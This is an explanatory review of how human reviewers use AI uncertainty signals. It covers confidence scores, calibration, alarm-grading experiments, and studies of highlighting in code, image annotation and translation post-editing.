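# How Many Uncertainty Signals Can a Human Overseer Use?

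## What is an uncertainty signal, and when has a reviewer used one?

An uncertainty signal is anything that accompanies an AI output and indicates how likely the output is to be wrong. It may be a number ("87% confident"), a label such as "low confidence", a highlighted phrase or a warning. It is meant to help a reviewer, the person who checks AI outputs and can accept, correct or stop them, spend limited time where it is most needed. Developers can produce such signals in many ways, but that doesn't settle how much of the information a person can use to make better decisions. This question matters for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI whose work is too abundant or too hard for them to check unaided.

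Land offices in Bangladesh keep ownership records in handwritten Bengali registers, which operators have digitised by typing out each page. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in government use, in which an AI model drafts the record from a scanned page and a member of staff checks the draft. The system stores a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every field, such as a plot number. If every field on a page scores at least 0.99 and no automatic rule has raised a warning (about duplicate plot numbers, for instance), the reviewer does a quick check, comparing the enlarged values with the scan and then either approving them with a single keystroke or opening the full editor. All other pages get a field-by-field review, and a second person approves every record.

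Munim and colleagues tested the score rule on register index pages from villages that the model had not seen in training. The rule passed 52.8% of the pages (2,702) to the quick check, and only 19 of these contained an error. It sent 97.2% of all the pages with errors to full review.

### Where confidence scores come from

Scores of this kind have four main sources, which differ in the resources they require and in how well they separate right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often a randomly drawn right output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

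The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own statement of confidence. A user asks for a percentage along with the answer, which works even when the model is reachable only through a text interface. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes these percentages as systematically overconfident, with high, round numbers. Small models' stated confidence can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models do much better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, though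 each model made fewer than ten errors, so the figures are rough. The confidence scores also changed with the wording of the request. When the researchers asked about the same fixed answers in equivalent terms, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Token probabilities are a second source. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and already computes a probability for each one, but providers of closed commercial models often don't give access to these probabilities. Someone must still choose how to combine them into one score. The land-record system scores each field by its lowest token probability and each page by its lowest-scoring field. This gave an AUROC of 0.946 for whole index pages. Using only the first token of each field gave 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, because a misread digit is often not the first digit.

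A third method runs the model several times on the same question and counts how often the answers agree. Each sample requires another full run, and the answers can agree on a mistake. In the trivia study, all three additional samples matched the original wrong answer on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement may be more useful when combined with another signal. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and found that averaging agreement with stated confidence over two samples worked better than either signal alone over eight. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from a similar average, but their study had so few errors that it was unlikely to detect one.

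The last source is a separate checking model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records of which exam questions eight language models had answered correctly. Its predictions for one of them, Llama3.1-8B, reached an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.805 for stated confidence without such training. They also found that a model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does.

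Setting a threshold turns a score into a flag, a request that the reviewer look at a particular output or passage. The same threshold can produce very different workloads. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight configurations of GPT-4o sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions into 21 topics. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but flagging every score below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs to a person, depending on the configuration. Part of this spread comes from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasoned before answering, the procedure may have read a token that came before the final label. An office that used the rule without noticing this could have had almost nothing to review, even though nearly a third of the labels disagreed with those of human coders.

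### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated if they match actual accuracy. For example, 80% of the outputs scored 80% should be right. Researchers often measure miscalibration as expected calibration error. They group outputs by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

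A system's scores can be well calibrated without separating right outputs from wrong ones, and they can separate them without being well calibrated. Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are wrong and it scores every output 98%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since exactly 98% of the outputs are right, but they don't help a reviewer decide which outputs to open first. The calibration error is zero and the AUROC is 0.5, a degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a second system scores every right output 60% and every wrong one 55%. Its scores are poorly calibrated, but a reviewer who opens only the outputs scored below 58% will find every error without opening any right outputs.

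The useless system can still do better on a measure that combines calibration and separation, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the system's score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The useless system gets 0.02 and the perfectly separating one gets 0.16, because errors are so rare that a constant high score is seldom far off. But the perfectly separating system is easier to repair. With a sample of checked outputs, a developer can map 60% to a higher value and 55% to a lower one, whereas no mapping can separate outputs that all have the same score.

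For a reviewer looking for errors, then, discrimination matters most. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), however, describes ranking alone as less useful for deployment, which is fair when a decision depends on the value of the score itself. In occupational coding, which assigns standard job codes to people's descriptions of their work, software can accept codes that score above a threshold and leave the rest to an expert. As *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, this works when codes scored at 95% are correct 95% of the time, because the office can then tell from the threshold what error rate it is accepting.

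### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

The terms for describing flags come from signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and instruments tell a signal from its background. A flag on a wrong output is a hit, and a flag on a correct one is a false alarm. A wrong output without a flag is a miss. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, whether or not they are flagged.

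Take 1,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and a detector that flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 18 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Right outputs | 98 (false alarms) | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags, about 16%, point to a real error. This share, the positive predictive value, equals H·b / (H·b + F·(1 − b)), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. The detector is a good one, but most of its flags are false because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 and it flags a tenth of the right ones.

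The share of flags that are real therefore depends on the base rate as well as the detector. If 20% of the outputs were wrong, this detector would raise 180 true and 80 false flags, so 69% of its flags would be real. In the alarm experiment reported in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) kept the hit rate at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 40%, and varied the base rate from 5% to 80%. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real, ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 as a result. The land-record system is towards the lower end of that range. About 13% of its index pages contained an error, and the published figures imply that roughly 27% of the pages it sent to full review did. When the share of real flags stays low for a long time, reviewers may respond to flags less and less, which is known as alarm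 fatigue.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a detector separates wrong from right, regardless of where its threshold lies. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56. At the same d′, a stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the hit rate would fall to about 59%, under the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width. The reviewer would then get about 22 flags, more than half of them real, but 8 of the 20 errors would go unflagged.

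Which threshold is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, and gives a rule for the best threshold. Under this rule, evidence justifies a flag when it is at least a certain number of times likelier if the item is wrong than if it is right. That number is the ratio of right to wrong items, multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in leaving a right item alone to what is at stake in catching a wrong one. The original threshold flags an item whenever the evidence is likelier if the item is wrong. Since the example has 49 right items for every wrong one, that threshold is best only if catching an error matters 49 times as much as avoiding a false alarm.

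The same terms describe the reviewer. Correcting an error is a hit, and changing a correct output is a false alarm. Review has two detectors in series, a machine and then a human, so the human can reverse the machine's correct decisions.

### What counts as using a signal

Decision theory sets an upper limit on the value of a signal. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines that value as the improvement in expected performance that a perfectly rational decision-maker would get from having the signal. The constant score of 98% has a value of zero. The detector in the example is valuable because a reviewer with time to check 116 of the 1,000 outputs would find up to 18 errors by following the flags, compared with two or three by choosing at random. Real reviewers may gain less because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes, people can misinterpret a signal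 or give it too much or too little weight.

A reviewer has used a signal when they make a better decision because of it, where "better" means more accurate, or equally accurate in less time. Showing that the signal caused the improvement is the harder part. A reviewer who opens a flagged output and fixes an error they would have caught anyway has gained nothing from the flag. Clicks and expressions of trust can't show whether the signal helped, so the evidence has to come from comparing decisions made with and without it.

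Even the land-record case does not fully meet this standard. Munim and colleagues timed four operators and found that checking drafts of full records was faster than typing them, 4.7 times faster on pages routed to the quick check and 1.9 times faster on pages routed to full review. Accuracy did not fall. But no operators checked drafts without the routing, and the drafts on quick-check pages also needed less correction. The study therefore shows that the system as a whole saves time, but not how much of the saving comes from the confidence score.

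The use of an uncertainty signal can fail at several points. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, requires that the relevant information be available, that overseers detect and interpret it correctly, and that they have both the ability and a workable way to intervene. It helps to divide the use of a flag into four steps, with checking as a separate step because a flag seldom shows what is wrong.

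The reviewer first has to notice the signal, which is harder on a crowded screen or late in a shift. The next step is to interpret what the signal implies about this output. In the example, a reviewer who treats every flag as proof of an error will be wrong five times out of six. Treating the absence of a flag as proof that the output is sound would miss two errors, and is one form of automation bias. The reviewer then checks whether the output is wrong by looking at the scan, rerunning the calculation or reading the source. Finally, the reviewer has to act, and the right action depends on more than the probability of error. Lin and colleagues contrast an AI agent that opens the wrong file with one that emails the wrong person. The two mistakes may be equally likely, but the email is harder to reverse, so it is worth interrupting the reviewer before the agent sends it.

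Losses at these steps compound. If a reviewer completes each step correctly nine times in ten, about 12 of the 18 true flags will lead to a correction, and a more sensitive detector would not recover the other six.

### Three meanings of "how many"

The question of how many uncertainty signals a person can use covers three different quantities, one of which is the number of levels on the scale. The land-record system computes a finely graded probability for each field but gives its staff two options, a quick check or a full review. Whether people could make good use of five levels, or a hundred, depends on how they interpret them.

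A second quantity is the number of flags within a single output, such as highlighted sentences in a report. The reviewer has to divide attention among them, and each one may change how the reviewer reads the rest. The third is the number of flags per hour, which limits how long the reviewer can spend on each.

The 116 flags in the example could run into any of these limits. If the outputs are 1,000 short answers reviewed in an eight-hour day, the reviewer gets 14 or 15 flags an hour, which leaves about four minutes for each if they do nothing else. If the outputs are instead individual claims in ten long reports, each report has about a dozen highlights. Grading the flags from "slightly doubtful" to "almost certainly wrong" might help the reviewer choose which to open first, but they would also have to judge what each grade means.

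## How many levels of confidence can people act on?

To use a finely graded signal, a reviewer has to tell its levels apart and respond differently to each. Psychologists had measured people's ability to tell levels apart by the mid-1950s, but the ability to respond differently to each level is the tighter limit.

### Telling levels apart

In an experiment on absolute judgement, a person hears or sees one stimulus at a time, with no other to compare it to, and says which member of a known set it was. When listeners identified tones by pitch, they never confused them if the set had only two or three tones, and rarely did if it had four. With five or more, they often made mistakes.

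Psychologists express this limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds one more bit, so choosing among eight takes three. As the set grew from 2 tones to 14, the information in the tones rose from 1 bit to 3.8, but the information in the listeners' answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error.

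Results were similar for other stimuli. People could identify about five levels of loudness (2.3 bits), four of saltiness (1.9 bits) and between 10 and 15 positions of a pointer on a line (up to 3.9 bits). The average for all single dimensions measured by 1956 was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels. Spreading the tones over a much wider range hardly helped. Varying several properties at once helped more, even when they carried the same information. People distinguished 4.1 bits when size, brightness and hue changed in step, compared with about 2.7 bits when only one of them changed.

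These limits apply to confidence shown as a shade, a colour or a marker on a bar. By the 1950s figures, a reviewer who sees a single highlight could identify about five levels of brightness, or eight to nine hues. Printed percentages avoid these limits because a reviewer can easily tell 83% from 84%.

But a reviewer who can tell 83% from 84% may have no reason to treat them differently. If the only choices are to accept an output or to check it, the reviewer only needs to know whether its score is above or below a threshold. As long as the harm from each possible mistake stays the same and the reviewer knows only the score, a hundred levels are no more useful than two divided at the right point. A third possible response, such as passing the output to a specialist, would justify a second threshold.

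### One, two or three alert levels

A likelihood alarm gives graded warnings that show how probable the danger is, while an ordinary alarm is only on or off. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms on people who were doing a tracking task while also watching four numbers for a signal. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely a signal was. Graded alerts could improve how people divided their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily add to the demands on it. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that people given likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms overall, but that those they do respond to are more likely to be real. The benefit was clearest when the workload was high.

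In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) directly tested how many grades an alarm should have. They had 44 master's students run a simulated chemical plant, doing two tasks at once. The students ordered chemicals by subtracting one three-digit number from another within 15 seconds, and they dealt with containers of the finished product, which arrived about six times a minute. An automatic checker showed a green light or an alert for each container, and the student had five seconds to decide whether to click "repair", with no other information. Students earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points each time they repaired a sound container or let a faulty one through.

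Each student used one of three versions of the checker. All three were equally good at separating faulty containers from sound ones (d′ = 1.7), and all raised 68 alerts in 100 trials, of which 30 involved a faulty container. They differed only in how they graded the alerts:

- The first version had a single red alarm, which was right 43% of the time.
- The second had red alarms that were right 88% of the time and yellow warnings that were right 29% of the time.
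- The third had the same red alarms, but divided the warnings into amber (right 50% of the time) and yellow (18%).

The students first practised on 100 containers, hearing a sound after every wrong decision, and the researchers then told them the true percentages. So unlike most users of a confidence score, the students knew what each level meant.

Students with the single alarm responded to an average of 38 of the 68 alerts. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms that are often false. Students with two levels responded to all 16 red alarms but only 12 of the 52 warnings. Those with three levels responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and 1 of the 34 yellow ones.

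We can estimate the number of wrong decisions from these figures by assuming that students chose at random within each level, since they could not tell one yellow warning from another. In the version with two levels, about 14 of the 16 red alarms were real, so repairing all 16 containers produces about 2 errors. The 52 yellow warnings covered about 15 faulty containers and 37 sound ones. Repairing 12 of the 52 at random means about 8.5 needless repairs, and leaving the other 40 alone misses about 11.5 faulty containers. The total is about 22 wrong decisions.

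| Alert levels | Alerts answered | Expected wrong decisions, given these responses | Expected wrong decisions, ideal responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 of 68 | 35 | 29 |
| Two | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 22 | 17 |
| Three | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 18 | 17 |

The students' actual errors fell in the same order, and both drops were statistically significant. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs. Neither the number of faulty containers that students missed nor their performance on the ordering task differed significantly between the versions. Under the random-choice assumption, needless repairs would fall from about 22 to 10 and then 9, and misses from about 13 to 12 and then 9. An experiment this small could easily fail to detect that drop in misses.

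The last column of the table shows how well someone could do by responding to the same alerts in the best possible way. Since either kind of error loses 2 points, this ideal responder repairs a container whenever it is more likely than not to be faulty. With the single alarm, the ideal responder ignores every alert, because only 43% are real, and makes 29 misses. With two levels, they repair after every red alarm (2 errors) and never after a yellow warning (15 errors). With three levels, the red alarms still produce 2 errors, and the yellow warnings now produce 6. Half of the 18 amber warnings are real, so 9 of those decisions will be wrong whether the responder always repairs or never does. The total is again 17 errors, so the third level doesn't improve an ideal responder's results.

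The students nevertheless did better with the third level. With two levels, they answered 23% of the yellow warnings, close to the 29% that were real. Psychologists call this habit probability matching. It led to about 20 errors on those warnings, while ignoring them all would have led to 15. With three levels, the weakest warnings were so rarely real that students almost never answered them, which brought them within one error of the ideal. The extra level seems to have helped by making the right response more obvious, although it added no information that could change an ideal decision.

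### Folding three levels into two

Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students with three levels had treated yellow warnings much like a green light and most amber ones like an alarm. These students may have reduced the scale to "act" and "ignore", with the dividing line between amber and yellow. If so, the benefit came from the position of that line rather than from the extra levels, and a single alarm with a stricter threshold should work just as well.

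Their laboratory in Berlin ran this comparison and published it in 2020. The experiment used the same two tasks, a new group of students (59 in the final analysis) and the same three versions of the checker, plus a fourth with a single alarm that sounded only for containers in the red and amber ranges. When this alarm sounded, the container was faulty 69% of the time, but it missed about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, whereas the original single alarm missed only one.

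The stricter alarm produced the best results. Its users responded to the alarms and left everything else alone, so consistently that they all made the same number of errors. Together with the checker, they separated faulty containers from sound ones better than any other group and let through the fewest faulty ones, even though their checker missed more of them. The version with three alert levels led to better separation than the original single alarm but not significantly better than the version with two, so the advantage that a third level had in the 2014 experiment did not clearly recur.

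The folding explanation only partly fits individual responses. Of the 14 students with three levels, 10 ignored at least nine in ten of the yellow warnings. Half of the group answered at least nine in ten of the amber ones, while the others mostly answered some and ignored others. So some people reduced the scale to two categories, but others kept a middle category that they responded to inconsistently. In the earlier experiment, the simpler alarm loses nothing if people always follow it. Someone who does so makes about 11 needless repairs and misses 6 faulty containers that the other versions would have flagged, for a total of 17 errors. An ideal responder with two or three levels would also make 17 errors.

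Older experiments with six and eight stages found some benefits over an ordinary alarm, but no advantage over four stages (three kinds of alert plus an all-clear). The evidence therefore supports a single well-placed threshold when people have two possible responses and only the signal to go on. Two or three alert levels are a reasonable compromise when a designer can't accept the additional failures that a stricter alarm would miss.

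A reviewer of AI outputs can usually check the output before deciding, but the students could not check their containers. *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) tested alerts that did lead to a check. Sixty students ran a simulated process while monitoring alarms for two kinds of fault. Acknowledging an alert opened the instrument readings needed to diagnose the fault. The ordinary alarms were right half the time. The graded system divided its alerts into "alarms" that were right 90% of the time and "warnings" that were right 10% of the time.

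The graded system made students much better at choosing which alerts to open. For the first fault, their sensitivity was 0.92, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary alarm, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But they tended not to respond to warnings at all. This mattered because the first fault could make the readings for the second misleading. When only the first fault had graded alarms, students tended not to check whether it had occurred, which made the alarms for the second harder to judge. These results suggest that if a review tool labels an output "slightly doubtful" to get people to glance at it, many will take the label to mean that the output is fine.

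### Percentages or categories

Many working systems already condense a score into a few categories. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, mention dental software that shows disease risk in three colours, and American mortgage software that classes applications as "approve/eligible", "refer" or "ineligible". They tested whether condensing scores this way improves decisions. They asked 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications whose outcomes were known. An AI model had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Every specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions: with no AI, with the percentage, or with a message saying whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. Correct approvals and correct denials earned the same bonus.

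Specialists who learned only whether the score was above 50 made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 70% when they saw the percentage and 68% without AI. They also took about three seconds less per application than when they saw the percentage. The benefit depended on where the scale was divided. Accuracy was 69% with the line at 30 and 67% with the line at 70, about the same as without AI.

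People can decide better with less information because, Dreyfuss and Hoong explain, they combine a score with their own opinion and often give one of them the wrong weight. Suppose a loan application scores 58, and a specialist who trusts their own judgment too much has mild doubts about it. The score is not enough to overcome those doubts, so they deny the loan. If they learn only that the score is above 50, it could be anything from 51 to 100, which is, on average, stronger evidence than a 58. They then approve the loan, which is the better bet. Pooling the scores this way also weakens the evidence when the score is really 95, so the net effect depends on how often each situation arises.

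In this experiment, the specialists' own reading of an application gave them no useful information that the AI didn't have. Always following the AI would have been 82% accurate, so overruling it lowered their accuracy even with the best signal. The case for hiding the percentage is weaker when reviewers have information that the AI doesn't, because the difference between 58% and 95% confidence then helps them decide when to overrule it.

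People often want a percentage anyway. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose, 69 asked for the percentage, 45 for a yes/no signal and 35 for no AI. About half of those who had earned most with a yes/no signal chose the percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and most preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because percentages seemed more exact. But the users disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

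Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a label of high or low confidence, and others saw 85% or 30%. The two formats did not differ significantly in how accurate people thought the answers were, although initial trust was slightly higher with the labels. Averaged over four ways of showing confidence, high rather than low confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The participants saw only one answer each and had nothing to decide, so they could not learn how reliable the signal was. The experiment is therefore good evidence about first impressions, but it can't show which format would help someone who reviews hundreds of outputs.

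Design guidance tends to favour categories. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends turning confidence values into concepts that people already understand or, where possible, into suggested actions. It recommends showing numbers where people expect statistics. The loan experiment supports the preference for suggested actions, since showing specialists "above 50" was in effect suggesting that they approve. It also shows that the quality of the suggestion depends on how well the threshold is chosen.

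If a model has to state its own confidence, the format can also change the signal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a test in which a model faced questions it should have been uncertain about. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to give a number, because it nearly always chose 5, the top of the scale. A developer who wants categories could therefore get different results depending on whether the model gives words or a number that is then converted. A fair comparison of formats has to start from the same underlying score, as the loan experiment did.

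### When a fine scale still helps

Software can use levels of confidence that a person can't. If it keeps the full score, it can sort a queue or move the threshold when fewer reviewers are on duty, while each reviewer still sees a simple flag. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the predictions were confident. They found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident, and that showing people its predictions added negligible benefit. Most of the score's value therefore came from using it to divide the work between the AI and people.

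A stored score also allows different thresholds for different people. Dreyfuss and Hoong used specialists' past decisions to estimate the best threshold for each of them. Their model would have moved about 45% of the specialists away from the common threshold of 50, with a predicted average gain in accuracy of 2.5 percentage points. Letting people set their own threshold may not achieve this. When asked, many specialists chose one above 50, although 50 had worked best for the group.

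The strongest reason to keep more levels is that some mistakes are worse than others. The best rule is to act when the probability of a fault exceeds c / (c + m), where c is the loss from acting needlessly and m is the loss from missing a fault. When the two losses are equal, as they were for the students, the threshold is 50%. If some of the containers hold a hazardous product, and missing a fault in one of them causes ten times the loss of a needless repair, the threshold for those containers drops to 1/11, or about 9%. Even a yellow warning, which has an 18% chance of being real, is then worth answering.

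If all 68 alerts were for hazardous containers, answering every one would lead to 39 needless repairs. Following the stricter single alarm would lead to 11 needless repairs and 6 additional misses, equivalent to 71 needless repairs because each miss counts as ten. For ordinary containers, the stricter alarm is better, with 17 errors compared with 39. No single alarm threshold is best for both, but someone who can see the yellow warnings can ignore them for ordinary containers and answer them for hazardous ones.

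If the software can identify the hazardous containers, it can apply the two thresholds itself, and the reviewer still needs only one kind of flag. But often only the reviewer knows how much an error would matter. A 10% chance that a translated date is wrong may not be worth checking in a newsletter, but it is in a letter that sets a court deadline. The translation software may be unable to tell the two apart, so it has to show the reviewer either the score or enough levels to set a different threshold for each document.

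## How many flagged passages in one output can a reviewer use?

A single confidence score for a long document can warn a reviewer that something in it may be wrong, while highlights also show where. Span-level highlighting marks phrases, sentences or whole claims, and token-level highlighting marks single words or pieces of words. Lines of code and regions of an image can be highlighted in the same way. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a tool for auditing language models that colours every token of an answer by its probability, in five bands, so the reviewer still has to decide which colours deserve attention.

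A highlight draws a reviewer's attention to one passage and away from others. It helps them find an error faster if the passage is wrong, but if the passage is sound, it wastes their time and may make them read the unmarked text less carefully. Whether one more highlight helps therefore depends on how likely it is to mark an error, how long it takes to check, and what the reviewer would otherwise have done with that time.

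### Redirecting attention within an image

People who prepare training data for self-driving cars often correct badly fitting boxes that an AI model has drawn around cars and pedestrians. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to show how uncertain the model is about each box's position. They randomly divided 120 people into two equal groups, and each person corrected the boxes in 15 street scenes, with about six boxes per scene. One group saw plain boxes, while the other saw boxes with borders coloured from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

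The researchers measured quality as the overlap between each box and the true one, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The model's own boxes had an average overlap of 86.9%. People without the colours raised this to 88.28% and people with them to 88.98%, a difference of 0.70 percentage points. That is small in absolute terms, but the colours increased people's improvement on the model's boxes from about 1.4 points to 2.1. The group with colours also worked 7.2% faster, taking 24.76 seconds per image instead of 26.69. The evidence for the speed gain is weaker, since it was significant in a one-tailed test but not in a stricter two-tailed analysis (p = 0.086).

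The colours helped mainly on the harder images, meaning those where the model was more uncertain on average. They made no significant difference to quality or speed on easy images, but improved quality on medium ones and saved about 2.8 seconds per image on the hardest.

Records of which boxes people changed help explain this. Without the colours, people were more likely to adjust low-uncertainty boxes than high-uncertainty ones. The colours reversed this pattern, and people who saw them left more of the low-uncertainty boxes alone. This saves time if the model's uncertainty reliably indicates which boxes are wrong, but it would let errors through if a misplaced box had low uncertainty.

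The colours did not significantly change how demanding people found the work. Average ratings of cognitive load were 3.02 with the colours and 3.23 without. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues conclude that the colours changed where people put their effort, but not how much effort they made. The estimated gain in overlap from the colours was 1.05 points for people who reported a low load and 0.28 for those who reported a high one, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

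### Why an unlikely word is often not an error

Colouring text by token probability is a different method, because it shows the model's estimate of how likely each token was to come next, not how likely the token is to be right. Suppose a sentence could equally well begin with "But", "Yet" or "However", and the model gives each about 33%. A rule that flags everything below 50% will flag whichever word the model picks, although all three are correct. Variable names in code are an extreme case, because a programmer can call a counter almost anything. The same rule can also miss errors, since a model that has learned a false date may give it a probability of 99%.

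Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, measured how much this matters. They asked 30 programmers to correct three short AI-written Python programs, with ten minutes for each. Every programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens the model had given a probability below 0.694, and once with highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. The researchers identified likely edits by having other programmers correct the same code and marking the tokens that at least four out of six changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters across the three programs), so any difference in results between them came mainly from where the highlights fell.

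| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests that the corrected code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were, but only marginally faster than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit over plain code on any measure, and one programmer said of these highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Many of them fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", where the program could have continued differently, and in one program obvious errors were not highlighted.

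The programmers kept 74% of the low-probability tokens when these were highlighted and 77% when they were not, so they were not simply editing whatever was highlighted. Highlighting likely edits had a larger effect, as they kept 35% of those tokens with highlighting and 54% without it. This larger effect is close to a best case, because the highlights came from people who had already corrected the same three programs. A tool for new code would have to predict the edits from records of other people's work.

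Good highlights may also make a reviewer stop too soon. In one program, the likely-edit highlighting marked only a stray zero. Deleting it made the program pass all the tests but left it wrong for one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight submitted the code with that mistake, about the same proportion as in the other two conditions. They did so after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights and 9.1 with low-probability highlights. With so few people, the shorter time is only weak evidence that they trusted the highlight to mark everything that needed fixing.

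Token-level colouring can also make people more willing to accept an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. People who saw every word shaded by its probability agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw plain text. Their accuracy was about the same (64.8% with shading and 65.7% without). Some found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

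People in another group saw a score for each step of the AI's argument. They opened a link to check the answer in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, perhaps because examining the scores felt like checking. The study can't separate the effect of finer detail from the effect of how the scores were produced, because the word-level scores came from token probabilities and the others came from the model's own statements.

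Highlighting has helped people find errors in text when the facts were easier to look up. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people compared products using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong information. When doubtful information was highlighted by colour, they spotted errors substantially more often and made better decisions. Even a well-placed highlight is of little use to someone who can't work out whether the marked passage is correct, which may partly explain why the medical participants did no better.

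### What professional translators did with highlights

Translators who correct machine translations are trained for this kind of review. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 of them the same medical abstracts and social media posts, machine-translated from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights from a trained error detector, and a third saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers measured this uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and recording how much each word's probability varied, which is a better guide than a single low probability. As a best case, a fourth group saw highlights on the words that at least two of three other professionals had changed. The highlights covered between 12% and 20% of the text.

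No kind of highlighting, not even the best case, made translators consistently faster. Individual differences in speed mattered more, and the study had too few translators to detect small effects, with only three per version in each language. Passages with a larger share of highlighted text took longer to edit. Two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them on medical abstracts, some taking up to twice as long, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term often requires research, while an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix, which would mean that most of the time a highlight adds is spent checking it.

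The highlights also changed how much people edited, but the direction differed by language. With highlights, the share of text that translators changed rose from 5% to 12–16% in Italian and fell from 14% to 9–11% in Dutch. Even in the best case, they changed only 37% of the highlighted text in Italian and 26% in Dutch, so professionals often saw no need to change a passage that their colleagues had changed.

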